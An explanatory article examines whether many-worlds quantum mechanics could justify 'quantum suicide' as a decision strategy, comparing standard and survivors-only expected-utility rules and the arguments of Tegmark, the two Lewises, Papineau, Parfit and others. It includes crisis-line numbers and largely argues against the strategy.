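# Quantum suicide as a decision strategy: can an agent reach its goals by counting only the branches in which it survives?

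## What is quantum suicide, and what strategy has been built on it?

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment in which an agent's survival depends on the outcome of a quantum measurement. Physicists devised it to show a difference between the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, and interpretations in which only one outcome occurs. Others have drawn a practical conclusion from it, often to challenge people who believe in many worlds. According to this reasoning, if the only outcomes that matter to an agent are those it survives, it could secure a very unlikely goal by making its survival depend on achieving that goal.

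The experiment is meant to test a theory, not to give advice. Most of the physicists and philosophers who have written about the strategy reject it, including leading defenders of many worlds.

If you are thinking about suicide, you can get help now by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Elsewhere, local emergency services can help.

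### One measurement with two outcomes

An atom of silver has a property called spin. A detector that measures the spin along a vertical axis gives one of two readings, up or down. Before the measurement, quantum mechanics describes the atom by a state that can combine both possibilities, which physicists call a superposition:

α|up⟩ + β|down⟩

The numbers α and β are amplitudes. A laboratory can prepare the atom so that each of them equals 1/√2. The square of 1/√2 is 1/2, and when physicists measure many atoms prepared this way, about half of them read up. This follows the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, under which the probability of any outcome equals the squared size of its amplitude. Everyone who works with quantum mechanics uses this rule, but they disagree about what happens to the outcome that the observer doesn't see.

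It arises because the Schrödinger equation, which governs how a quantum state changes over time, is deterministic and never selects one outcome over another. The traditional remedy is an extra postulate: at a measurement the state "collapses", at random, into one of its components. Hugh Everett, an American physicist, dropped the extra postulate in 1957. As Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, presents it, Everett's theory then has a single postulate, that every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation. Measuring devices and observers get no exemption. If the equation also covers the person reading the detector, a measurement looks like this:

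(α|up⟩ + β|down⟩) ⊗ |ready⟩ → α|up⟩ ⊗ |sees up⟩ + β|down⟩ ⊗ |sees down⟩

The sign ⊗ joins the states of two systems into one, and the arrow stands for the passage of time. Nothing on the right-hand side marks one term as the real one. Each term contains an observer who remembers getting ready and has seen one definite result. The terms are branches, and both observers are successors of the person who set up the measurement, meaning later people who continue that person's memories and character.

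Branches separate through decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings rapidly destroys any detectable interference between them. Decoherence is a matter of degree, so there is no exact moment at which one branch becomes two. Everett did not postulate a special event in which the universe splits, and Tegmark complains that very few physicists have read Everett closely enough to notice this.

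Each branch has a weight, which is the squared size of its amplitude. In the example, each branch has weight 1/2. The physicist Lev Vaidman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), calls this quantity a world's "measure of existence". Weighting branches gives the same probabilities as counting them when the amplitudes are equal, but not otherwise. If the atom is prepared so that the squared amplitudes are 1/3 and 2/3, the formula still has two terms, with one observer in each. Counting them would give each outcome a probability of 1/2, but experiments show that the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, the same as the weights.

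Whether weights in many worlds can justifiably be treated as probabilities is a hard question, and much of the later argument depends on it. Both outcomes will occur, and an observer who understands the theory knows that, so it is unclear what the observer could be uncertain about. Vaidman answers with the example of a sleeping observer. While the observer sleeps, colleagues perform the measurement and move the bed into one of two rooms according to the result. Each successor then wakes and, before looking around, doesn't know which room this is. This ignorance of where one is, possible even for someone who knows everything about the world as a whole, is called self-locating uncertainty. It gives the word "probability" something to refer to, but it doesn't determine what the probabilities are. Vaidman therefore adds a postulate that observers should set their probabilities in proportion to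 the weights. Other physicists and philosophers have tried to derive the same rule from symmetry or from principles of rational choice, but critics have disputed every derivation.

Given the rule, a believer in many worlds should expect the same laboratory results as anyone else. If an observer measures ten atoms, each with equal amplitudes for up and down, the final state has 1,024 branches of equal weight, one for each possible sequence of results. The observer has recorded four, five or six ups in 672 of these branches, and ten ups in only one. Tegmark points out that as the number of atoms grows, almost all the branches contain a record that looks like a run of fair coin tosses, which is why a deterministic theory can look random to the people it describes.

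### Tying a life to the outcome

Tegmark, a cosmologist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, circulated his version of the thought experiment as a preprint in September 1997 and published it the following year. The leading interpretations of quantum mechanics gave identical predictions for every experiment anyone had performed. He could think of only one experiment that could distinguish many worlds from collapse using existing technology.

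In outline, the agent lives if the atom reads up and dies if it reads down, with no time to learn the result first. With the observer's state now written as alive or dead, the formula for the measurement becomes:

(1/√2)(|up⟩ + |down⟩) ⊗ |alive⟩ → (1/√2)(|up⟩ ⊗ |alive⟩ + |down⟩ ⊗ |dead⟩)

Mathematically this is the same as the ordinary measurement, with two branches of weight 1/2 each. But it leaves only one successor who can report a result, whereas an ordinary measurement leaves two.

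Tegmark's reading of the formula depends on a distinction between two ways of describing a world. The outside view is the mathematician's description of an evolving quantum state with all its terms, in which the agent both lives and dies. The inside view is what an observer within that state perceives. Tegmark argued that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the measurement, and that this observer finds the result to be up. So the agent should expect, with certainty, to find the result up in this round and every later one. If collapse is real, only one outcome occurs each time, and the agent can expect to last a round or two at best.

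Under collapse, the agent's probability of surviving ten rounds is 1/1,024, which is also the weight that many worlds assigns to the branch in which the agent survives them. The two theories disagree about whether a survivor is certain to exist. Tegmark noted that in almost all of the final state, the agent's colleague has watched the agent die. He also thought that the survivor would have strong evidence for many worlds, which nobody else would have reason to accept.

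The British physicist Euan Squires had already described an observer in this position in 1986, in *The Mystery of the Quantum World*. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the logician Bruno Marchal each arrived at the idea independently soon afterwards. Moravec's version appeared in his book *Mind Children*, which *After Life* (Moravec 1989) dates to October 1988, although some histories give 1987. Marchal's appeared in a French conference paper, also in 1988. Everett left nothing in writing on the subject, and his biographers give conflicting accounts of whether he believed that his theory made him immortal.

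### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of quantum suicide tend to mix up a claim about what to expect, a claim about evidence and a claim about what to do. Each claim needs its own argument, and a person can accept one without the others.

One claim about quantum suicide is that an agent facing a quantum risk of death should expect to survive. *The Mystery of the Quantum World* already contains the argument, which *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* sets out as follows. One branch contains a living observer and the other a dead one. If there is no life after death, nobody can observe having died instantly. The observer can therefore observe only survival, so its subjective probability is 1. Quantum immortality extends this claim from the laboratory to every danger a person could meet, and holds that people should always expect to find themselves alive.

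Supporters of many worlds disagree about whether the experimenter should expect to survive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls the two camps immortalists and mortalists, and puts the Tegmark of the 1990s among the immortalists. He later came to think that the experimenter should expect only the ordinary chance of survival. The mortalists include the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, both of whom have defended many worlds at length. They see no compelling reason to treat an agent's own death differently from any other outcome.

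According to the claim about evidence, an agent who survives the experiment has learned something in favour of many worlds. Papineau denies this as well, but what the agent should infer afterwards is a separate question from what it should predict beforehand.

The claim about action is that an agent can obtain an unlikely goal by making its survival depend on the goal. This strategy requires more than either of the other claims provides. Even if the agent should expect to survive, it doesn't follow that it should be indifferent to the branches it won't experience. People who are sure that death is the end of experience still write wills and buy life insurance, because they care what happens after they are gone. To get from "I will only ever find myself alive" to "I may ignore everything else", the agent needs a rule for choosing between acts that counts only the branches in which it is alive.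 That rule is a claim about value and isn't part of the equations of quantum mechanics.

The claim about survival as evidence supports the strategy even less. An agent could be convinced of many worlds on ordinary scientific grounds, such as the awkwardness of collapse, without ever having survived anything remarkable. It would still have to decide whether to count only the branches in which it survives, and the evidential value of survival would have no bearing on that decision.

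### The lottery

Most people learn of the strategy through a story that Bruce (2004) tells in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, a popular book on many worlds. An agent buys one ticket in a lottery with odds of about 1 in 100 million and arranges to die unless the ticket wins. After the draw, every surviving version of the agent is extremely rich. Bruce calls the story a classic and reports that sceptics have often put it to people who say they believe in many worlds. The sceptics argue that anyone with that belief must also believe that this is an infallible way to become wealthy, and they ask why believers do not do it.

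The story includes an argument meant to answer the worry that nearly all versions of the agent are gone. If there were infinitely many versions to begin with, one in every 100 million of them is still infinitely many, so there are as many versions as before, and all of them are now rich.

This arithmetic does not support the strategy. On the same assumptions, infinitely many versions of someone who buys a ticket without the arrangement about survival also win, yet nobody concludes that people who buy lottery tickets should expect to be rich. Infinitely many versions also lose, and comparing these infinities does not establish which result to expect or how much each should matter. Physicists who work with many worlds use weights for that purpose, and the winning branches have one part in 100 million of the total weight, with or without the arrangement.

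In the lottery, the strategy changes only the losing branches, which make up 99,999,999 parts in 100 million of the total weight. In those branches the agent dies instead of living on no richer. The winning branches have the same weight as they would have had anyway, and the agent is just as rich in them. The proportion of winners among the agent's living successors rises from almost none to all, but only because the losers are dead. An agent who cares about every branch has lost nearly everything and gained nothing. The strategy can look like a gain only to an agent who has already decided that the branches in which it is dead do not count.

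Bruce has heard some believers in many worlds answer the challenge by saying that they would not want to leave versions of their families poor and grieving in the branches where the ticket lost. He finds this reply disturbingly weak. The families' grief is a good reason to refuse, but it is an incomplete answer to the challenge because it leaves out the agent's own death.

Vaidman gives a more general answer, which applies whatever a person's circumstances. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he discusses a version of the strategy that the philosopher Peter Lewis examined in 2000, in which the only surviving successor ends up a multi-millionaire. Vaidman says he would decline the offer. He argues that people who accept many worlds should care about all the worlds that follow from an act in proportion to their measures of existence, and the worlds in which he is dead would far outweigh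 the one in which he is alive and rich. A believer in many worlds who reasons this way declines for the same reason as a believer in collapse, who sees a tiny chance of wealth and a near-certainty of death.

That settles the matter for anyone who accepts Vaidman's principle, so a defender of the strategy has to replace it with another rule.

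## What decision rule does the strategy need?

A rule recommends the lottery scheme only if it ranks "win or die" above "win or live on as before". The usual formula for rational choice never does this for an agent that prefers ordinary life to death, but adding a single division to the formula reverses the ranking.

### Expected utility and the standard rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what an act will lead to. The agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number that reflects how much it wants that outcome. It then multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results to get the act's expected utility. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the example of choosing between walking and taking the bus. Walking has an 80% chance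 of an outcome worth −5 and a 20% chance of one worth 5, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. Taking the bus is the rational choice if its expected utility is higher than −3.

The zero on this scale is a convention, like the zero on the Celsius scale. If an agent adds 1,000 to the utility of every outcome, the total for every act rises by 1,000 and the ranking stays the same. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) summarises a well-known theorem about preferences between bets. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, and there are enough bets to compare, they determine a unique set of probabilities and a set of utilities that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. So the statement "death has utility zero" is meaningless until the agent also assigns a utility to ordinary life.

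Decision theorists designed this method for uncertainty about which outcome will occur, but in many worlds every outcome occurs. The physicist David Deutsch adapted it by changing what the formula ranges over. As *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) explains, he replaced the possible states of the world with the branches that follow a measurement, and he kept the formula. Consequences became things that happen to individual copies of the agent on particular branches. Death is an awkward case for that description, because no copy remains to whom anything further can happen. The standard rule gives the branch a value anyway:

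standard score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here w is the weight of a branch, v is the value the agent places on that branch, and the sum covers every branch that follows the act.

*One world versus many* (2009) objects to this rule for a reason unrelated to death, which is that the sum need not be finite. Suppose each branch in an infinite series has half the weight of the one before but is three times as bad. Each branch then contributes more to the total than the last, and the sum goes to minus infinity. The survivors-only rule has the same problem if the agent is alive in those branches, so the objection doesn't favour either rule. The problem doesn't arise in the example below, which has only three possible outcomes.

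### The same sum, divided by the weight of the living

Peter Lewis, whose version of the strategy Vaidman rejects, stated the change to the formula in an argument meant to discredit the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many worlds. He wanted to show that the interpretation gives absurd advice about risks of death. Papineau (2003), in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, quotes the key step. If an observer has successors in only some of the outcomes, Lewis wrote, the probabilities of those outcomes "need to be renormalized until they sum to one". As a rule for choosing, this becomes:

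survivors-only score = (sum of w × v over the branches where the agent is alive) ÷ (total weight of those branches)

Papineau describes the disagreement as a choice between two premises. The first is that an agent should weigh the good and bad outcomes for its successors. The second, which he prefers, is that it should weigh good and bad outcomes "whether or not you have a successor to experience those outcomes".

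Suppose an agent has a goal that it will reach by chance in branches with a total weight of one in a million. A branch in which it reaches the goal is worth 100, one in which it lives an ordinary life is worth 50, and one in which it dies is worth 0. The agent can leave things as they are or accept a scheme under which it dies unless it reaches the goal.

If it declines, it is alive in every branch. The total living weight is 1, dividing by 1 changes nothing, and the two rules agree:

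declining, either rule: (0.000001 × 100) + (0.999999 × 50) = 50.00005

If it accepts, they disagree by a factor of a million:

accepting, standard rule: (0.000001 × 100) + (0.999999 × 0) = 0.0001

accepting, survivors-only rule: (0.000001 × 100) ÷ 0.000001 = 100

Death has the value zero, so under the standard rule the branches where the agent dies add nothing to the sum, but they still count in the weight over which the agent averages. The survivors-only rule removes them from that weight as well. Similarly, a student who scores 90 in two exams and misses a third averages 60 if the school records a zero and 90 if it leaves the missed exam out. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which defends the survivors-only way of thinking, states explicitly that branches without a successor are "discarded altogether" rather than given a utility of zero.

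Under the standard rule, a larger prize doesn't make the scheme a better choice. As in the lottery, the winning branches have the same total weight whether the agent accepts or declines, so the prize adds the same amount to both scores. Accepting always lowers the score by 0.999999 × 50, or 49.99995, even if the goal is worth a billion.

Under the survivors-only rule, the odds against the goal do not affect the score for accepting. A chance of one in a trillion also gives 100, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The prize does not have to be large either. If reaching the goal were worth 51, accepting would score 51 and declining would score 50.000001. An agent following the rule would accept death in branches with 99.9999% of the weight so that the rest could be slightly better than ordinary life.

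If an act leaves the agent alive in no branch, the rule gives it no score, since that would mean dividing zero by zero. So the rule can't rank certain death below any alternative. But if the agent survives in any branches, however small their total weight, the act is scored on those branches alone.

### What death would have to be worth

Could a follower of the standard rule reach the same verdicts by taking a different view of how bad death is? Let S be the total weight of the branches in which the agent survives an act, A the average value of those branches, and D the value of death. The standard score is then:

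(S × A) + ((1 − S) × D)

The survivors-only score is A. If an act carries some risk of death (S < 1), the two scores are equal only when D = A. The survivors-only rule therefore scores each act as the standard rule would if death were worth the average value that act's survivors get, which is 100 in the example.

The table shows how the score for accepting depends on the value of death. Declining scores 50.00005 throughout.

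| Value of death | Accepting, standard rule | Accepting, survivors-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −999.9989 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 50 | 50.00005 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the standard rule, accepting is as good as declining only if death is worth as much as ordinary life. An agent that values death less than ordinary life should decline. The survivors-only column never changes because it doesn't depend on the value of death.

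No single value D for death makes the standard rule always match the survivors-only rule, though the last row might suggest that a very high one would. If an agent must choose between a certain life worth 90 and an act after which it dies in half the branches by weight and has a life worth 100 in the rest, the survivors-only rule favours the act, since 100 is more than 90. The standard rule favours it only if half of 100 plus half of D is more than 90, which requires D to be above 80. If the certain life is instead worth 50 and the agent's life in the surviving branches is worth 40, the survivors-only rule favours the certain life. The standard rule does so only if half of 40 plus half of D is less than 50, which requires D to be below 60 and so rules out every value above 80.

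The implied value of death therefore has to change from act to act, and it depends on things that don't affect the branches where the agent dies. If the prize in the original example rose from 100 to 1,000, the implied value of death would also rise to 1,000, even though those branches would be unchanged. This looks suspicious, and whether a rational agent could choose this way is a question about the axioms of decision theory. The changing value does at least show that the strategy's defenders don't simply think death is less bad than other people do.

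### A selfish agent can still decline

The rule may also seem to express selfishness. The reply that Bruce heard, about leaving versions of one's family to grieve, suggests that only concern for others would stop a believer in many worlds from trying the scheme.

The numbers in the example could belong to a completely selfish agent, one that values its own ordinary life at 50, its absence at 0, and everyone else at nothing. Even this agent declines under the standard rule, by a margin of almost 50 points. Papineau explains why. If a future is valuable to me because it contains my experiences, then a future without them is worth less to me, and expected utility depends only on such comparisons. The selfish agent only needs to prefer being alive, and doesn't need to think that being dead feels bad or feels like anything.

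An agent can also care about other people and still apply the survivors-only rule to itself. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* amends Papineau's wording to allow for this. The agent considers only its living successors when it assesses value that comes from its own experience. This restriction doesn't apply to things it cares about for other reasons, such as the grief of the people it loves.

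Suppose the two kinds of value simply add together, and the agent subtracts an amount G for the harm to others in each branch where it dies. Accepting then scores 100 − (0.999999 × G), which equals the 50.00005 for declining when G is exactly 50. The agent therefore refuses the scheme only if its ties to other people are strong enough to put G above 50. The amended rule is more humane than the original, but it still gives no weight to the loss of the agent's own life.

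### An agent with missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model death explicitly. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about its surroundings and acts to collect as much reward as possible. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. If it assigns 0.4 to each of the only two possible observations, its chance of death is the remaining 0.2.

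They proved that such an agent chooses as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, though nobody programmed that zero into it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If every reward drops by one, so that living never earns more than zero, death becomes the best outcome available and the agent chooses it. If the agent's probabilities summed to one, the shift wouldn't change its choices, because the value of death would drop along with the other values.

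Renormalising would turn each 0.4 into 0.5 and leave no chance of death. The shift in rewards would then be harmless, but the agent would ignore danger. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe an environment in which a safe act gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky act gives 2 but has an even chance of ending everything. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always choosing the safe act scores 1 and always choosing the risky act scores 2/3. After renormalisation, the risky policy would score 2, so the agent would choose it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has to mean death. If it does, they argue, one must assign a value to histories that end.

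### Which future does the agent prefer?

An agent that knows the physics can compare whole futures, including the parts in which it is dead. It doesn't need to settle whether it "believes in" quantum immortality, though people often discuss the strategy in those terms. Utility doesn't have to measure how satisfied the agent will feel. People write wills and buy life insurance, for example, because they care about what happens after they die.

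In the example, the two futures differ only in the branches where the agent misses its goal. In those branches, the agent lives an ordinary life if it declines the scheme and dies if it accepts, so choosing the scheme means preferring the future with the deaths.

*Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) treats the decision in much this way. Many worlds is deterministic, so an agent that knows the set-up and its consequences doesn't have to allow for real chance or ignorance. It should choose the outcome it wants most. On this account, rationality doesn't determine what to want, although humans tend to want many of the same things because they are products of evolution.

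An agent could have that preference, caring only about how well its living successors do on average and not about how much weight they have. Average utilitarianism, the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare, has the same structure. It faces the familiar objection that an average can rise merely because those below it disappear, as the losers do in the lottery.

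Few people seem to hold this preference once they see it spelled out. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* reports many conversations with advocates of the strategy and concludes that they all really wanted more weight for their successors and did not expect the scheme to reduce it. The conversations were informal and held with a critic of the strategy, so they are weak evidence about advocates in general. But anyone who reasons as those advocates did has misunderstood the scheme, which cuts the weight of the agent's living successors from 1 to 0.000001.

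An agent can understand this and still prefer the scheme without making a mistake about physics, but it needs a reason to care about the average outcome in the branches where it survives and not about the total weight of those branches. Defenders of the scheme usually argue that the agent can be certain of finding itself in one of them.

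## Why have some philosophers and physicists thought one should expect to survive?

The argument is that an agent should be certain of surviving because it can only find itself in a branch where it is alive. Peter Lewis and David Lewis each developed this argument carefully around 2000, and neither welcomed the conclusion.

### Peter Lewis's offer

In a thought experiment by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, a cat in a sealed box lives or dies depending on whether a radioactive atom decays. In *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, Peter Lewis (2000) imagined an agent invited to join the cat for an hour. The atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that hour, and the agent dies if it does. Unlike the lottery, the offer comes with no prize, but an agent that refuses runs a significant risk of an unpleasant, though not life-threatening, punishment. As Papineau reports the case, Lewis also stipulates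 that the agent doesn't care about the suffering of friends and relatives, so it has only its own fate to consider.

Lewis starts from the premise that Papineau rejects, that an agent should weigh the good and bad outcomes for its successors. The premise leads to the usual advice for someone outside the box who is betting on whether the cat will live. The bettor will have one successor who wins and one who loses, and should bet only if the odds are better than evens.

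An agent inside the box has one successor, who is unharmed, so renormalising gives a 100% probability of coming out unharmed. Suppose ordinary life is worth 50 and death 0, as before, and refusing brings a 40% chance of a punishment that reduces the value of the agent's life to 30. Refusing then scores (0.6 × 50) + (0.4 × 30) = 42. Accepting scores 25 under the standard rule and 50 under the survivors-only rule.

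Lewis meant this absurd advice as an objection to many minds, Bryce DeWitt's version of many worlds, and the "many histories" approach of Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle. A believer in any of these theories can reject the advice by denying the premise that only successors count, so the argument needs an independent reason to accept that premise.

### David Lewis on expecting an experience

David Lewis, one of the leading metaphysicians of the twentieth century, offered such a reason. He presented it in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001, published in 2004, after his death, as *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* His argument, using "weight" for what he called intensity, runs roughly as follows:

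1. If there is no collapse, an agent should divide its expectations among future experiences in proportion to the weights of the branches that contain them.
2. The expectations that this rule governs are always expectations of experience.
3. There is no experience of being dead.
4. So the branches where the agent is dead receive no share of its expectations, and the branches where it is alive divide the whole amount between them.

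*Expecting Immortality* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes the central claim that one should never expect the experience of being dead "to any degree at all, because there is no such experience".

Suppose a measurement has three outcomes. The agent dies in branches with weight 1/2, sees a green light in branches with weight 1/3 and sees a red light in branches with weight 1/6. The uncorrected rule gives green a probability of 1/3. Lewis's correction divides each weight by 1/2, the total weight of the branches in which the agent survives. This gives green 2/3 and red 1/3, so green is still twice as likely as red. Even a believer in collapse would do the same calculation to answer the question "If I survive, which colour will I see?" Lewis thought that in a world without collapse the agent could use these probabilities without the condition "if I survive".

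Papineau complains that Lewis insists on the second premise without arguing for it. People expect things they will never experience, such as the weather a century from now. But the premise is more plausible under the many-worlds interpretation than otherwise. Every outcome will occur, so if the weights describe any uncertainty, that uncertainty must, it seems, be about what the agent itself will see.

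According to Papineau, Lewis also concluded that agents who should never expect to die can ignore the risk of death when making decisions. But Lewis was not recommending many worlds. He argued in the lecture that the no-collapse view has a problem with probability, an argument Papineau answers in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004). Lewis also feared that survivors would often be in a terrible condition. The philosopher Paul Tappenden quotes Lewis's verdict from the lecture in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* (2023): "Everett's idea is elegant, but heaven forefend that it should be true!"

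David Lewis knew that wishing a theory were false, even with good reason, is no evidence against it. His position is therefore harder for a believer in many worlds to dismiss than Peter Lewis's. If David Lewis is right, the believer can't reject the conclusion just because it is horrible.

### Is the survivor the same person?

Both arguments assume that the survivor is the agent, or is close enough to being the agent that the agent can anticipate the survivor's experiences. Even an ordinary measurement makes this hard to explain. If Alice measures an atom's spin, one later person sees up and another sees down. They are two different people, so they can't both be Alice, and they have equally good claims to be her. Tappenden (2023), in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Quantum Mechanics*, spells out the worrying consequence that Alice would then have no reason to believe she will still exist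 after the measurement.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using imaginary cases such as a machine that copies a traveller's body. He argued that once we know which later people continue the agent's memories and character, and how they came to do so, there is no further fact about which of them is "really" the agent. He concluded that the agent has reason to care about someone continuing its mental life in the right way, rather than about identity itself.

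Much of the appeal of expecting to survive comes from this view. Suppose the agent lives in one branch and dies in the other. The survivor remembers the agent's childhood, carries on with its plans, and cannot tell from experience that its branch has a weight of 1/2 rather than 1. It is related to the agent much as any person is related to who they were the day before. If there is no further fact about identity, it is hard to say what more the agent would need in order to survive.

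*Expecting Immortality* considers a simpler case, in which a person splits in two like an amoeba and one of the two dies before ever waking. The original person can then anticipate only the survivor's experiences. But if the one who dies wakes first, even briefly, the original person should partly expect to have that short experience and then no more. The argument for expecting to survive therefore works only if the agent has no experience in the fatal branch after the split.

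Parfit's view leaves open how much an agent should care about a successor whose branch has a small weight. Greaves (2004), in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, agrees that mental continuity captures much of what matters in survival. She proposes that an agent who knows it will split can make decisions without being uncertain about anything, by caring about its successors in proportion to the weights of their branches. Such an agent can regard the survivor as a full continuation of itself and still count it as a loss that the survivor's branch has only half the original weight.

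Tappenden prefers stage theory, which the philosopher Ted Sider proposed in 1996. It holds that a person is a momentary stage in a longer history. "Alice will see up" then means that a later stage, continuous with her in the right way, sees up, not that Alice is identical to someone who later sees up. She can have two such stages, so she will be the person who sees up and will also be the person who sees down, but she will never be the pair of them. Tappenden admits that the theory has odd results, such as that a prisoner is never the same person as the one who committed the crime. But the prisoner *was* that person, and Tappenden thinks this could be enough to justify the punishment.

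According to stage theory, something will exist in the future only if it has later stages. An agent facing a quantum risk of death has a later stage in the branch where it survives, so it will exist. The other branch contains no dead person that the agent will be. If stage theory is right, the agent can truthfully say "I will survive".

David Lewis had proposed a different account in his 1976 essay *Survival and Identity*. He held that when a person seems to split, there were two people all along. Before the split they shared a body, as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. The philosophers Simon Saunders and David Wallace extended this idea from people to whole worlds, each of which runs from the big bang to the end of time. They adapted it to many worlds because it gives the agent something to be uncertain about before a measurement, namely which of these worlds it is in.

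This version counts against expecting to survive, because a world doesn't end when an agent in it dies. If the agent dies in half of the worlds by weight, it should give a probability of 1/2 to being in one of those worlds, and so to dying, just as it would under collapse.

If the account is applied only to people, the answer depends on when the agent dies. Lewis defined a person as the largest possible collection of stages that are all linked by mental continuity. If the agent lives for even a moment after the split in the fatal branch, that moment belongs to a second person with a shorter life. In that case, two people were present before the split, and one of them was about to die. But if the agent has no stage in that branch, there was only ever one person, who survives.

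Tappenden has criticised the shared-history account on other grounds. According to *Saunders and Wallace reply* (Saunders and Wallace, 2008), he objects that they give no mechanism by which words refer to the right things, and that they apply rules from cases without branching to cases with it. They reply to the first objection that they had already explained the rules. In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, Tappenden (2019) adds that their account brings back chance in disguise, since an agent in each world sees one result that it could not have predicted. These objections don't concern death, but they matter here because an agent that accepts the whole-world version has no reason to expect survival with certainty.

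### What does "he will survive" mean?

These accounts disagree partly because "he will survive" has no single clear meaning in a branching world. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković examined the phrase in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004), which addresses an apparent violation of the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that confidence in an outcome should match its objective chance. The experimenter survives only if the atom reads up, which has a 50% chance, yet he is supposed to be certain of surviving.

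Ćirković asks where the experimenter is in the instant after the measurement, before the result has taken effect. There are three possible answers:

- **In every branch.** "He will survive" then means that he survives in at least one branch. The chance of this is 100%, so he should be certain of it.
- **In no branch.** The people in the branches are new individuals who have replaced him. His chance of surviving is zero.
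- **In some branches but not others.** He exists in the branch where the atom reads up, and someone else has replaced him in the other. His chance of surviving is 50%, as it would be under collapse.

In each case the experimenter's confidence matches the chance, so the Principal Principle holds. According to Ćirković, it seemed to fail only because people confused the claim that the experimenter will survive with a claim about the atom's spin. He says Squires's and Tegmark's versions of the experiment rely on the first reading.

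That reading makes both survival and death certain. If "he will survive" is true because he survives in at least one branch, then "he will die" is also true, because he dies in another. Ćirković acknowledges in a note that both sentences might be true even though joining them with "and" seems to produce a falsehood.

### The missing half of the agent's expectations

Tappenden has defended the survival inference for about two decades. Ćirković reports that Tappenden criticised Papineau in *Analysis* in 2004 and sided with the inference, though he disagreed with Peter Lewis about whether it was a problem for the many-worlds interpretation. In his 2019 paper, Tappenden treats branch weight as objective probability and says that if the up branch has a weight of 0.7, an observer should give a probability of 0.7 to seeing up. *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* keeps this principle and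 applies the theory to quantum suicide. Tappenden writes there that the surviving branch has a probability below one, but that the agent can still be sure it will be a person who has survived, however many times it repeats the experiment.

He reconciles these claims by distinguishing what will occur from what the agent will observe. Before the spin measurement, Alice is certain that she will be someone who sees down, because such a person will exist, but she gives observing down a probability of only 0.3. If the agent's survival is certain only in this sense, the agent has no more reason to accept a place in the box than Alice has to bet everything she owns on down.

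A defender of the inference can reply that death differs from Alice's case. Her expectation of seeing down is less than 1 because she has to divide her expectations between a successor who will see down and another who will see up, but an agent with only one successor doesn't have to divide them. *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (Wallace 2003) describes a view on which an agent about to branch should expect to become one of its future selves. If the agent has just one future self, this view seems to imply that it should expect to become that one, though Wallace himself doesn't expect the experimenter to survive for certain.

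Suppose the surviving branch has a weight of 1/2. Tappenden's principle gives observing survival a probability of 1/2, and no other observation can receive the other half. The agent could assign the remainder to survival, as David Lewis did. Or it could leave the remainder unassigned, as AIXI does, and treat it as the chance of observing nothing more. *Expecting Immortality* raises a similar possibility by asking whether people can have "negative expectations", which would consist only in not expecting further experiences.

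Lewis's point that there is no experience of being dead is compatible with both options. It shows that the agent shouldn't expect to experience being dead, but not that the agent's expectations of other experiences must add up to 1. They would add up to 1 if the agent were already certain of having another experience, but that is what the argument was meant to prove.

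## Is it a mistake to leave out the branches where the agent dies?

Critics have mostly argued that the strategy depends on a false belief, for example that the survivors gain something from the deaths in other branches. Its advocates have held several such beliefs. But a defender can give up all of them and still say that the fatal branches don't matter to the agent, which is harder to refute.

### Why would only successors count?

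Papineau could not find a clear argument in Peter Lewis's paper for counting only successors, so he considered three possible arguments and rejected them all.

One argument for leaving out the branches where the agent dies is that only experiences have value, and those branches contain none of the agent's experiences, good or bad. Papineau replies that a person can sensibly care whether their secret garden will flourish after their death, even if no conscious being will ever enjoy it. He also points out that the argument doesn't depend on there being many worlds. It would apply equally to an agent in a single world with an even chance of living or dying. Living would be fine and dying would count for nothing, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the risk. Nobody accepts this advice in a single world, so something must be wrong with the argument.

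The philosopher Mark O'Brien, whose paper *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* is the fullest recent defence of counting only the surviving branches, concedes the point. But he thinks many worlds makes a difference, because the agent's experience is certain to continue somewhere, whereas in a single world it may stop. If Parfit was right that mental continuity is what matters, then death in one branch ends nothing and only means that the agent has not split in two.

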